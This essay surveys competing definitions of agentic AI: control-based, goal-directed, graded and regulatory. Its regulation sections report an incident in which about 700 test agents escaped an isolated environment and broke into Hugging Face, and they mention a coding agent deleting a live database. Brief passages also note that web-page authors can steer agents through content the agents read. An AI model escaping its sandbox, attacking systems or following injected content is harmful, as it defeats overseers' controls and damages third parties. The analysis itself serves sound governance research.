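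Researchers can apply this reading to source code. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) sorts 13 coding agents by what determines the next step. In nine of them, including Codex, the model selects the tools and directs the exploration. The scaffold, which Guo and colleagues call the harness, is the software around the model. In two systems, Agentless and AutoCodeRover, the scaffold sets the sequence and calls the model at fixed points. In Aider, the user drives the process and the model has no tools to call. Prometheus is a hybrid. All 13 are listed as coding agents, but at least three do not qualify as agentic on the control view.

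The control view is therefore less opposed to structural definitions than it may seem, because what decides the next step is part of a system's structure and can be written into such a definition. Mishra and colleagues could adopt the view by stating that "iterative control" requires the policy to select the kind of step each time. This would exclude FLARE, as they want, but also IRCoT, which they include.

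The test is much harder to apply without the source code. Anthropic, which popularised the control distinction, could not use it in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use Claude in their own products. The researchers could not see how those products worked or reliably link separate requests into one session. They therefore defined an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, and analysed 998,481 individual tool calls. This definition could include a fixed workflow in which the model makes one tool call.

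The second reading also identifies only the component that control passes through, not the ultimate source of that control. Foster notes that agents interpret outside content with the same mechanism they use for instructions, so the author of a web page may determine the next step through the model.

### How much choice is enough

A model that picks one of two branches has some control, but much less than one that can run any command in a shell. Ou divides control into three decisions: the output of each step, which step comes next and which steps are available at all. In an ordinary chain of model calls, the model decides only the output of each step. In a router, it also chooses the next step. The highest of Ou's six levels covers systems that build and remember their own tools, such as Voyager, which learned skills in the game Minecraft and reused them in later runs.

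*Adaptive-RAG* (Jeong, Baek and colleagues, 2024) describes a system near the lower end. Before any search, a small language model sorts each question into one of three groups. The main model answers the first group from its training, while the system searches once for the second group and repeatedly for the third. "Paris is the capital of what?" should need no search. It takes four steps of reasoning to work out when the captors of Malakoff, whom the question does not name, arrived in the region around Philipsburg. To train the sorter, Jeong and colleagues ran all three strategies on sample questions and labelled each question with the simplest strategy that got it right. If all three failed, they based the label on the type of dataset the question came from.

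The sorter decides the control flow, so Adaptive-RAG roughly fits LangChain's definition. But the sorter chooses only once, from three options that the designers wrote, and cannot change its choice after seeing what a search returns. Tang and colleagues treat this as routing rather than agentic retrieval. They require the model to respond to what it has found, which is a principled reason to exclude a single choice made at the start.

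Hybrid systems are harder to classify because the answer depends on which part you look at. In Prometheus, the model selects tools within each stage of a graph, while the scaffold controls movement between stages. The whole follows a fixed workflow, but each stage contains something like an agent. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) proposes a design in which ordinary code handles the control flow and calls the model only for steps that need reasoning. However, the model's judgments can trigger further functions that make their own model calls, so the full pattern of calls is determined only at run time. Anthropic's guide describes a similar case, in which a central model divides a job into subtasks that nobody specified in advance. The guide classifies this as a workflow, even though the model decides much of what happens next.

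None of these works gives a threshold for deciding whether hybrid systems are agentic. The control view can rank many systems, but a yes-or-no rule would have to specify which decisions the model must make.

### The price of model control

The control view does not imply that agents are better than workflows, and Tang and colleagues warn that more model control is not always better. They cite Adaptive-RAG's 2024 timings, which are now mainly of historical interest because models and hardware have changed. Answering without a search took 0.35 seconds per query, a single search took 3.08 seconds and repeated searching took 27.18 seconds. The sorter sent 9%, 53% and 38% of questions to these strategies, respectively. Leaving out the sorter's own time, the average is about 12 seconds per query, less than half the time needed to search repeatedly for every question.

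Searching repeatedly on every question would also have made some answers worse. On questions that needed only one search, repeated searching took about nine times as long and lowered the F1 score, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, by 3.7 points. However, these figures compare less searching with more. The repeated strategy was itself a preset procedure, so its 27 seconds do not measure the time added by letting a model choose the path.

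Lwin and Kumar (2026) tested that more directly in *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*. They had language models translate programs from COBOL, an old business language, into Python. In one version, code fixed the order of tools, checks and retries. In the other, the model chose the tools, their order, the repairs and when to stop. Both versions used the same models, prompts, tools and source programs.

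| Result, across three models | Fixed control | Model control |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of tests with the right output | 96.1–96.9% | 95.8–96.4% |
| The same share at the 5th percentile of runs | 95.1–96.2% | 94.1–95.8% |
| Runs that passed every test | 87.2–91.0% | 90.6–93.7% |

Fixed control did slightly better on average and in bad runs, and it used up to 3.5 times fewer tokens per successful translation. But model control more often produced a program that passed every test. Lwin and Kumar conclude that fixed control saves money without reducing quality, though that might not hold for a customer who needs a fully working program. The task also suits a fixed workflow unusually well because it has clear stages and automatic tests. The result could easily be different for a task whose steps nobody can list beforehand.

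Choosing the next step also takes computation. Tang and colleagues point out that having the main model decide whether to search requires at least one extra pass through the model. If the search is a simple keyword lookup, that pass uses more computation than skipping the lookup would save.

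## The goal view, on which agency is goal-directed behaviour

On an older view, a system is an agent because it pursues a goal, regardless of what its parts are or what decides its next step. A person, a bacterium and a coding program could all be agents in this sense, although they have almost no structure in common. It is hard to establish that a system has a goal because goals, unlike loops, usually can't be found by inspecting source code.

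### Definitions from the 1990s

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, worried that "agent" might become a "noise" term, much as Bent complained thirty years later. They described a weak and fairly uncontroversial sense of the word, in which an agent has four properties:

- Autonomy: it works without direct intervention from people or other systems, and has some control over its actions and internal state.
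- Social ability: it exchanges messages with other agents, and possibly with people.
- Reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in time to changes.
- Pro-activeness: it also takes the initiative in pursuit of goals.

In one imagined example, a digital assistant detects an email accepting its user's conference paper and starts looking up travel options without being asked. An assistant that only displayed the email would be reactive but not pro-active.

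In a stronger sense, an agent is a system that researchers describe or build using mental concepts such as belief and intention. Wooldridge and Jennings draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called something an intentional system if people can predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Being an intentional system seems to them necessary for being an agent, but it is less clear that it is sufficient, because almost anything qualifies. The computer scientist Yoav Shoham pointed out that one can coherently describe a light switch as an agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to. The description is useless, though, because we can already explain what the switch does by its wiring. Wooldridge and Jennings therefore reserve "agent" for systems whose simplest consistent description requires beliefs and desires. An awkward consequence is that a system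 might stop being an agent once engineers found a simpler mechanical account of it.

*Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) proposes a definition to separate agents from ordinary programs. It defines an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses and acts on that environment over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", and thereby affects what it senses later. A payroll program doesn't meet this definition because its output doesn't normally affect its later input, and because it runs once and then waits to be called again. An agent's agenda can count as its own even if a designer built the goals in.

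A thermostat meets this definition because it senses a room's temperature and keeps turning the heating on or off in response, which changes its own later readings. Franklin and Graesser accepted this, but thought the class of agents was too large to be useful until someone added further properties, such as learning or planning. In *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998) granted that a thermostat is autonomous and situated in an environment. They argued that it is not an agent because it is incapable of flexible action, by which they meant being responsive, pro-active and social.

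### Norms that come from the system itself

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, objected that most such definitions rely on undefined terms like "action" and "goal". They proposed three conditions of their own, which they call necessary and jointly sufficient:

- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, without needing an observer to do it.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the active source of what happens between it and its environment. A gliding bird supplies little of the energy for its flight, but it steers by adjusting its wings, so it is acting.
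- Normativity: the system regulates what it does by a norm that it generates itself, so it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

They use cases to argue that each condition is necessary. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of their own tremors, but the tremors follow no norm, so they are not actions. When a cat warms her kitten, the result meets the kitten's needs, but the cat is the source of the interaction. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions, since it builds its own membrane, drives its own movement and needs the food to survive. A planet, by contrast, cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, puts the difference more generally, writing that in autonomous systems norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria.

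Their case for sufficiency is that they find it very hard to conceive of a system that meets all three conditions and is not an agent. This is weaker than a proof, but Mishra and colleagues don't claim sufficiency at all.

Barandiaran and colleagues do not think that an agent has to be alive, but they exclude systems that only satisfy norms imposed from outside, such as one that optimises a function someone else has fixed. Codex would presumably not qualify, because the user sets the task and the program's existence doesn't depend on completing it. This definition poorly describes how developers use "agentic", since it would rule out nearly everything they apply the word to. However, Barandiaran and colleagues wanted a workable concept for studying simple organisms and robots, and they did not expect it to fit every legitimate use.

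### A causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that people can check by experiment. Roughly, an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The chances of getting the cheese are:

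- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- going left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

Now suppose experimenters change the probability of cheese on the right from 0.9 to 0.1 and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. The two figures swap, so a mouse that is after the cheese starts going left. A mouse that turned right out of habit would keep turning right. Both mice behave the same until the cheese moves, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them beforehand.

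Further experiments can separate goals from means. If the ice changed so that the mouse usually slid the wrong way, a cheese-seeking mouse would again switch sides. But if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would ignore changes in the ice. So the mouse values its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn this reasoning into an algorithm that uses the results of such experiments to label each variable as a decision, a goal or neither. They prove that the labels are correct under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose the best available action. The method can fail when these assumptions don't hold. For instance, if a human and a robot share a single goal, the algorithm treats them as one agent.

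Suppose someone replaces a thermostat's heater with a cooler. The thermostat still switches the device on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so by this test it is not an agent. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say much the same about systems trained by reward. The training process would adapt to a changed environment, but the finished policy generally would not, because it is no longer updated.

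Language-model agents are harder to classify. The model's parameters are also frozen, but Codex adds the results of its commands to the prompt. If a project's usual test command stopped working, the error message would enter the prompt and the model could try another command. One could say that Codex has changed its policy, or that it has followed the same policy with a new input.

### Functional agency

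In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) build on the causal definition. They say that a system has functional agency if it meets three conditions, each of which can be met at different levels.

| Condition | What the system can do | Levels, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Action generation | Produce actions towards an objective, using information from the environment | Reactive: responds only to the present input. Stateful: uses a summary of the situation. Epistemic: draws on flexible knowledge and beliefs |
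| Outcome model | Represent how actions relate to outcomes | Association: what tends to go with what. Intervention: what an action would cause. Counterfactual: what would have happened if it had acted differently |
| Adaptation | Change its behaviour when those relations change, so that it still does well | Contextual: adjusts to the current context. Parametric: updates its own parameters. Reflective: rethinks how it learns or its whole strategy |

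Miehling and colleagues describe functional agency as a spectrum with three components: generating actions, modelling outcomes and adapting. Humans get the highest level on all three. An autonomous car is stateful, models the effects of its interventions and adapts to context. A thermostat generates actions reactively but has no functional agency, because it has no outcome model and cannot adapt.

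They rate a language model as stateful, associative and contextual. These ratings give it some level of every condition, so even a chatbot without tools would have some functional agency, although it lacks the tool mediation that the structural view requires. The "associative" rating, from March 2025, looks too low for a current coding agent, which can change a line of code, rerun the tests and see what difference the change made.

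Functional agency requires a system to find its own means to a goal, but a user can supply the goal. This is the main difference from Barandiaran and colleagues' account. Foster's account of policy generation also allows a user to supply the goal.

### The thermostat as a test

The definitions give different answers about the thermostat:

| Definition | Is a thermostat an agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
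| Franklin and Graesser | Yes | It acts over time and affects what it later senses |
| Jennings and colleagues | No | It is not capable of flexible action |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | No, by implication | Its norm comes from its designer and user |
| Kenton and colleagues | Not by itself, but yes with its design process | Only the designers would adapt to a changed heater |
| Miehling and colleagues | No | It has no outcome model and cannot adapt |

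Counting a thermostat as an agent is a defect in a definition only for some purposes. It is a defect if the definition is meant to match ordinary usage, since most people would not call a thermostat an agent. Technical usage is looser, and *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) notes that some approaches in artificial intelligence extend agency to thermostats and allows that different fields may need different concepts. Franklin and Graesser wanted the broadest class of agents, which others could then narrow, so including the thermostat was not much of a problem for them. The same definition would be useless in a safety rule, because the rule would apply to every building with a thermostat.

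Excluding the thermostat does little to support a definition either. The definitions that exclude it do so for different reasons, and they probably classify Codex differently, which makes Codex a better test. Codex can take the initiative within a task and adapt to errors, so it arguably satisfies the definitions of Jennings and colleagues and of Miehling and colleagues. It does not generate its own norms, so it fails the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues.

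### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can settle whether a thermostat is an agent without first choosing a reference frame, a set of commitments about how to apply the conditions for agency. They split the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues into four and argue that each depends on the choice of frame.

1. **Boundary.** Someone has to say where the system ends. A thermostat could be just the controller, or it could include the sensor and the heater. With a language-model agent, the boundary could go around the model alone or around the model and its harness.
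2. **Source of action.** When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the fall does not originate in the wall, whereas a bird's wingbeat does originate in the bird. Identifying the source requires a causal model, and the answer depends on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues concede this about their own method. If a modeller left the cheese out of the mouse example, the method would label the mouse's position as its goal.
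3. **Goal.** One can describe any system that has outputs as if it had a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of setting the room to 20°, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. Even the hypothesis that a system values all outcomes equally is consistent with whatever it does. Some further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, has to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones.
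4. **Adaptivity.** A policy that assigns a fixed action to every input gives different outputs for different inputs, so one could call it adaptive. The assignment itself never changes, so one could also call it fixed. The question about Codex and the broken test command is an example of this.

A system is an agent if, given a boundary, it is the source of its actions, has a goal and adapts to pursue it. Whether a system meets these conditions depends on the frame, so Abel and colleagues conclude that it is or isn't an agent only relative to a frame.

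Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) also support the step about goals in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They examine a measure that scores a system by how well we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is optimising some goal. In an example of a mouse looking for cheese, they replace the cheese with a black hole that the mouse will reach whichever way it goes. Random wandering is then as good as the best strategy, so the mouse's behaviour can't show whether it wants to reach the hole. They also ask how an observer could distinguish a player whose goal is to win a tennis match from one whose goal is to win by a certain margin. In their view, such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system.

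Researchers have continued to measure goal-directedness anyway. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that Everitt and colleagues measured it relative to what a language model can do, and found that it differed from plain performance. The paper also notes that identifying a goal from behaviour requires strong assumptions, including perfect utility maximisation, that are unlikely to hold for language-model agents.

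Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of a perspective instead of a system, and therefore not objective. This objection mostly restates Abel and colleagues' conclusion without identifying a faulty step in their argument. Kagan and colleagues also propose an objective necessary condition for agency: a system's earlier activity must change how it processes information. A thermostat fails this condition, but they classify it in two ways, listing on/off thermostats among systems without memory and "bang-bang" thermostats, which are also on/off devices, among systems with internal states.

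Barandiaran and colleagues gave a stronger argument in 2009. If a system has a boundary only because an observer drew one, that observer, also an agent, needs another observer to draw theirs, and so on without end. Some systems must therefore define their own boundaries, as a cell does by making its membrane. This gives organisms a principled boundary but doesn't help with software, whose boundaries people assign. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that their account of asymmetry also leaves some choices to the modeller.

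The best reply, I think, is that needing a frame is different from getting a new answer in every frame.

Abel and colleagues show at most that every verdict rests on some commitments. A person probably counts as an agent, and a rock probably does not, in every frame anyone has a good reason to use. Their claims about the separate conditions vary in strength. They hold that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries, and that the verdict about goals depends on an arbitrary choice for nearly all systems. They claim only that the frame changes the verdict about adaptivity for many systems, and the verdict about the source of action in some cases. They acknowledge that they have no formal proof of the general claim.

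Once someone has fixed the frame, the rest can be a matter of fact. Given the variables in the mouse example, the mouse either changes direction when the cheese moves or it doesn't. Speed also depends on a frame without being a matter of opinion, since a train passenger is at rest relative to the seat and moving relative to the track. This reply is weak because it needs a way to tell good frames from bad ones. Abel and colleagues suggest choosing frames by how well they help people predict or explain a system, but leave the details to later work.

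A list of conditions for agency can therefore be objective only relative to a stated frame, and this applies to the structural list too. If the system is defined as Codex's model alone, it has no loop and keeps no state between calls, because the harness runs the loop and resends the history each time. If the system includes the harness, it has both a loop and working memory. Both descriptions are accurate, so an inspector has to know which system the list is meant for.

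The four conditions have one advantage over the goal view. None of them mentions a goal, so they avoid the step in the argument where the choice of frame is widest. A structural definition can stipulate where the boundary goes and how much of a query the system must compose itself. A goal-based definition has to do the same, and must also specify which of the many goals that fit a system's behaviour it really has.

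## The graded view and the definitions regulators use

Some of the definitions described so far rank systems as well as classify them. Miehling and colleagues, for instance, treat functional agency as a spectrum. On the graded view, the ranking matters more than the classification, because agency comes in degrees along several dimensions and a yes-or-no test hides important differences. Suppose one program searches a library catalogue until it finds an answer, and another trades shares until it reaches a target. Both may have a loop, queries composed at run time, tools and working memory, so a test for those four features would put them in the same class, even though only the trading program can lose a lot of money.

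### Dimensions of agency

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), by Chan and colleagues, listed four features that tend to increase agency but avoided defining agency itself. The features are goal-directedness, long-term planning, underspecification (nobody tells the system how to reach its goal) and directness of impact (the system affects the world without a person in between). Later that year, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI, proposed four different features: goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution, which is how much the system can do with little supervision.

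Bent matches independent execution with directness of impact, and goal complexity with long-term planning. The first match is loose. A research assistant that works unsupervised for a week and then gives its report to a person who decides what to do would rate high on independent execution but low on directness of impact.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions of an agent and settled on four dimensions, each graded from 0 to 5:

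- Autonomy is how far the system acts without outside direction. At level 1 it automates a single task, and at level 5 it does everything without oversight.
- Efficacy is how much the system can change its environment, and how much that environment matters to people.
- Goal complexity runs from a single goal pursued fairly directly, at level 1, to a system that generates its own goals, at level 5.
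- Generality runs from one task, such as a single game, to every cognitive task that humans perform.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use a grid to set a system's efficacy level from its impact and its environment. Impact is constrained (1), intermediate (2) or comprehensive (3), and the environment is simulated (1), mediated by people (2) or physical (3). Every cell fits the formula E = i + j − 1, where i is the impact and j is the environment. A self-driving car with intermediate impact in the physical world gets 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. A system that can only observe gets 0 in every environment. The formula gives a step up in impact the same weight as a step up in environment, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that the weights may need adjusting.

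They applied the scheme to four systems, all of them now old:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

One system is clearly more agentic than another only if it rates at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this standard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks above ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and the Waymo car ranks above AlphaGo. The standard does not rank the other three pairs. For example, the car has more autonomy than Claude but works in fewer domains, so which is more agentic depends on how much weight each dimension gets.

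Kasirzadeh and Gabriel intend the profiles to guide oversight. They suggest that periodic review may be enough for a system at autonomy level 1, while one at level 4 may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. They also point out that the same model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and setting, so a regulator would have to rate each deployment separately.

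But the grid probably needs a separate column for direct action on software, which is the ordinary case for current agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define a mediated environment as one where the system acts only through people, and a physical environment as one with tangible objects. A coding agent that deletes a company's live database fits neither definition, because it acts directly, and perhaps irreversibly, without touching an object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Claude 3.5 Sonnet as acting mainly in a mediated environment, but note that it can also act more directly through software.

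The graded view also keeps two necessary conditions that are yes-or-no. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that something is not an agent if it has no goal or cannot influence its environment. Requiring a goal brings back the problem of establishing that a system has one.

### Thresholds with grades above them

Other schemes make the threshold explicit and grade only the systems that pass it. Bent uses the word "agenticness" for the degree to which a system has the characteristics of an agent, because "agency" carries too much philosophical weight. To count as an agent at all, a system must meet three requirements:

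- It must take actions that measurably and persistently change its environment.
- It must pursue goals through several steps of planning and action, adjusting them to its environment.
- It must keep a representation of the environment's state that carries over between interactions.

Simple chatbots, basic classifiers and old-fashioned expert systems fail Bent's test for agentic systems. Bent grades the systems that pass as threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal complexity, temporal coherence (keeping track of things over time), learning and adaptation, and autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner passes, but it only reaches the threshold level on environmental interaction and goal complexity, because it has simple sensors and one job. It reaches the intermediate level on temporal coherence, because it stores maps and its cleaning history, and on autonomy,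 because it can handle basic errors and return to its charger. It cannot learn from experience, so it seems to fall below the threshold level for learning, but Bent doesn't require learning.

Bent's requirements and the four structural conditions can give different results for the same system. A system that looks up how Gianni Versace died meets all four conditions of Mishra and colleagues, but it changes nothing except its own memory, so it arguably fails Bent's first requirement. Bent also warns against classifying systems by architecture alone, since one system can qualify as an agent while another with a similar design does not. A language model with tools may or may not be an agent, depending on what the tools do and how the developer connected them.

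*What is an Agent?* (Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz, 2025) uses two thresholds. A system has minimal agency if it has a goal, perceives its environment and can act on it. It is an agentic system if it also has iteration (a repeated cycle of perceiving and acting), adaptation to feedback and termination (a defined stopping condition). *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) describes this scheme and builds on it.

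A thermostat plausibly has minimal agency on this scheme, if a goal supplied by its designer counts. It isn't an agentic system, because its work has no end point. But requiring a termination condition raises the same problem as requiring a step limit. A coding agent with no stopping condition would drop to the lower class, and a rule that placed duties only on "agentic systems" would not cover it.

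Liu and colleagues' framework, which organisations can use to assess their own agents, shows users how agentic a system is but doesn't include this in the risk rating. It also waives the "action" condition for knowledge assistants. The checklist may not offer "action" for these systems, and they can have minimal agency with only a goal and perception.

The risk rating depends mainly on twelve other dimensions, each scored from 1 to 3. These include how much authority the system has to act, how many other systems it can reach, whether people can undo its actions and how sensitive its data are. A single score of 3 makes a system high risk, as does the highest of five autonomy levels. Liu and colleagues also average the twelve scores and use a cut-off of 1.5, which they say helps to separate medium from low risk. But the average can't change the result, because an average of 1.5 requires at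 least one score of 2 or more, which already makes the system at least medium risk.

In Liu and colleagues' examples, an autocomplete tool for programmers totals 14 points, an average of 14/12 ≈ 1.17. It is medium risk because it scores 2 on memory and on data sensitivity. A decision-support system averages 1.42 but is high risk because it handles highly sensitive data. Liu and colleagues argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset one high-risk property. That is reasonable, but it turns a graded scheme back into a set of yes-or-no tests, though these concern matters such as reversibility rather than whether a system is "agentic".

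### How regulators describe agentic systems

Most existing law doesn't use the word "agentic". Osmond and Jego (2026) surveyed eleven legal, policy and industry documents in *Mind the Gap* and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI.

The EU AI Act covers agents under its general definition of an AI system. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, has a similar definition that also refers to varying levels of autonomy. Both definitions treat autonomy as a matter of degree without setting out the degrees, and both cover chatbots and coding agents equally.

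Data protection authorities have been more specific, though only in guidance. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes agentic AI as a system that reasons, plans, uses external tools, has persistent memory and pursues complex goals without step-by-step instruction. It reserves the term for systems that coordinate several agents, as distinct from an "AI agent". The UK Information Commissioner's Office acknowledges that the term has no legal definition. It describes agentic AI as language models combined with other tools and able to "plan, reason, take actions and learn".

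The other government descriptions also differ. New Zealand's guidance for businesses describes a system that performs tasks for a user "by designing its workflow and using available tools", which is close to the control view. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency is closer to the structural view. It defines an AI agent as software that perceives inputs, maintains an internal state, and selects and carries out actions through tools. It adds that the agent works towards defined goals within assigned permissions. The definition includes two of the four structural conditions, tools and persistent state, almost directly, and the accompanying description of a perceive, reason and act cycle includes the loop.

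The most prominent American proposal, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, takes a different approach. It would let people use software agents of their choice on large online platforms. Senator Mark Warner's office published a discussion draft in June 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), Warner introduced the bill on July 21 and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

The draft applies to a "custodial user agent", a software-based agent that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform on the user's behalf. The authorisation must be transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. Large platforms are those with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States. The definition doesn't mention a loop, memory or a language model, and the draft doesn't define "software-based agent". The accompanying press release, *Warner Unveils Discussion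 Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026), describes AI agents as acting "autonomously or according to preestablished rules", so a fixed script could apparently qualify. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the bill's subject more narrowly, as programs that use an AI model to plan, act and use tools.

Under the draft, a custodial user agent must protect the user's data, follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, avoid foreseeable harm and keep real-time records of its actions. It must also act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, and no contract can waive these duties. Its provider must register with the Federal Trade Commission. The duties follow from the agent's relationship with the user, much as a lawyer's duties follow from having a client.

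The definition itself requires some good behaviour. An agent with undocumented or unlimited authority isn't a custodial user agent, so the duties don't apply to it, although a platform may deny access to agents from unregistered providers. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill doesn't address an agent that controls the user's own browser and appears to the platform as the user.

### A loop or a scale

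Osmond and Jego reject the idea that autonomy has levels. An ordinary language model produces one output for each request, whereas an agent runs in a control loop. They argue that reducing human supervision is not enough to turn the first into the second, because someone has to build the loop and connect the tools. Even the most advanced model has no agency if it only writes text, while a small, old model becomes "highly agentic" in a loop that can change a database.

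This is a strong argument against judging agency by how advanced a model is, as Osmond and Jego accuse the G7 countries of doing, but a weaker one against treating agency as a matter of degree. They describe autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the execution of a tool call, and a system can require confirmation for some actions but not others. Suppose one coding agent asks for approval before every command, a second only before deleting files, and a third never. All three have the same loop, but the third is more autonomous than the first.

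Liu and colleagues describe this range by the user's role, using five autonomy levels from Feng and colleagues. The user is an operator at the first level, then a collaborator, a consultant, an approver and finally an observer. So adding a loop can be a change in kind, even though systems with a loop can have many different degrees of autonomy. Osmond and Jego also treat agency as a matter of degree when they call a system "highly agentic" and when they require "minimal human intervention" in their proposed definition.

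Their objection to requiring memory or multiple agents is stronger. A coding agent that has no long-term memory and coordinates no other agents doesn't fit the European Data Protection Supervisor's description of agentic AI, but it can still delete files. Osmond and Jego say that such definitions create a safe harbour for these systems. That overstates the current legal position, since the Supervisor's text is only guidance and the AI Act applies to AI systems whether or not they are agentic. But a future law that copied the description would not cover this coding agent.

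Their own definition has a different gap, because it requires an agentic system to operate "within prescribed instructions and guardrails". Read literally, this excludes systems without guardrails, which are the ones that most need a regulator's attention.

Osmond and Jego sensibly want regulators to examine tool permissions, access controls and the sandbox, the isolated environment in which an agent runs. But they also claim that an agent's instructions and permissions strictly limit what it can do, and an incident in July 2026 counts against that. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part, exploiting security flaws. A regulator who had read only the agents' documented permissions would have underestimated what they could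 do.

### Authority and place in a workflow

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, objects to technical feature lists more generally. Its *Lost in Definition* compares how technology companies and consultancies describe agents, using seven features: autonomy, reliance on a language model, learning, memory, planning, collaboration and perception. Autonomy was the only feature all the companies required, and they disagreed about what it meant. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while McKinsey calls a customer-service chatbot a rudimentary agent.

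CSIS is mainly concerned with military use. It argues that agency emerges from the relationships between a system, the people who use it and their institution. A buyer should therefore ask about more than the system's parts. CSIS proposes six questions:

- Where does the system sit in the workflow? It might suggest options, pass on information or carry out decisions.
- What can it start by itself, and what needs human approval?
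- Does it work in a team with people or with other agents?
- Who is responsible when it acts?
- How do earlier design choices and work processes shape its outputs?
- Which human routines does it disrupt?

For example, a military staff might buy what looks like a simple planning assistant. It only suggests courses of action, but officers start to debate alternatives less, and nobody is sure who is responsible for a bad plan. An inspector who checked the assistant's loop, tools and memory would find nothing alarming.

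A defender of the graded view can accommodate much of this. The second question is about autonomy, and Liu and colleagues already score authority to act, reach into other systems and the scale of possible harm. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include the setting in their efficacy rating. CSIS itself recommends rigorous testing for "high-autonomy, tool-using agents touching critical systems" and allows lighter evaluation for advisory tools with little autonomy. This approach is graded and relies partly on the technical features that CSIS considers insufficient. It could also give the planning assistant a lighter evaluation, but CSIS says that even then evaluators should look beyond technical measures to the effect on decisions and accountability.

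The question of responsibility is harder to fit into the graded view, because people assign responsibility, and a system doesn't have more or less of it. Two identical agents have the same profile, but different people can be answerable for them. Even the AI AGENT Act, a bill built around delegation, doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorisation. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected.

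### A structural trigger for legal duties

Suppose a law applied to every system in which a language model's output selects tool calls in a loop. The table compares this condition with two of the definitions above, as if the European Data Protection Supervisor's description were binding.

| System | Loop with tools | European Data Protection Supervisor | AI AGENT Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent that starts each job afresh | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
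| A search agent that only reads a company's documents | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| A fixed script that a user authorises to reorder groceries on a large platform | Not covered | Not covered | Probably covered |
| The agents that broke into Hugging Face | Covered | Unclear | Not covered |
| A planning assistant that only gives advice | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The structural trigger has clear advantages. It covers the coding agent, which the Supervisor's description misses, and an official could often check it from source code before anyone uses the system. It also covers the agents that attacked Hugging Face. No user had authorised them to deal with the platform, so they would not have been custodial user agents. (Warner cited the attack when he presented the bill, but he also proposed a separate bill on testing advanced models before deployment.)

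The same trigger is too broad. It would impose the same duties on the search agent and the coding agent, even though the search agent can do far less damage (it could still reveal confidential material). That might be acceptable for a cheap duty, such as keeping a log, but it would be hard to justify for expensive testing. Grades are most useful here. A law could use the loop to decide which systems to register, then use reach, reversibility and data sensitivity to decide how much more to require of each.

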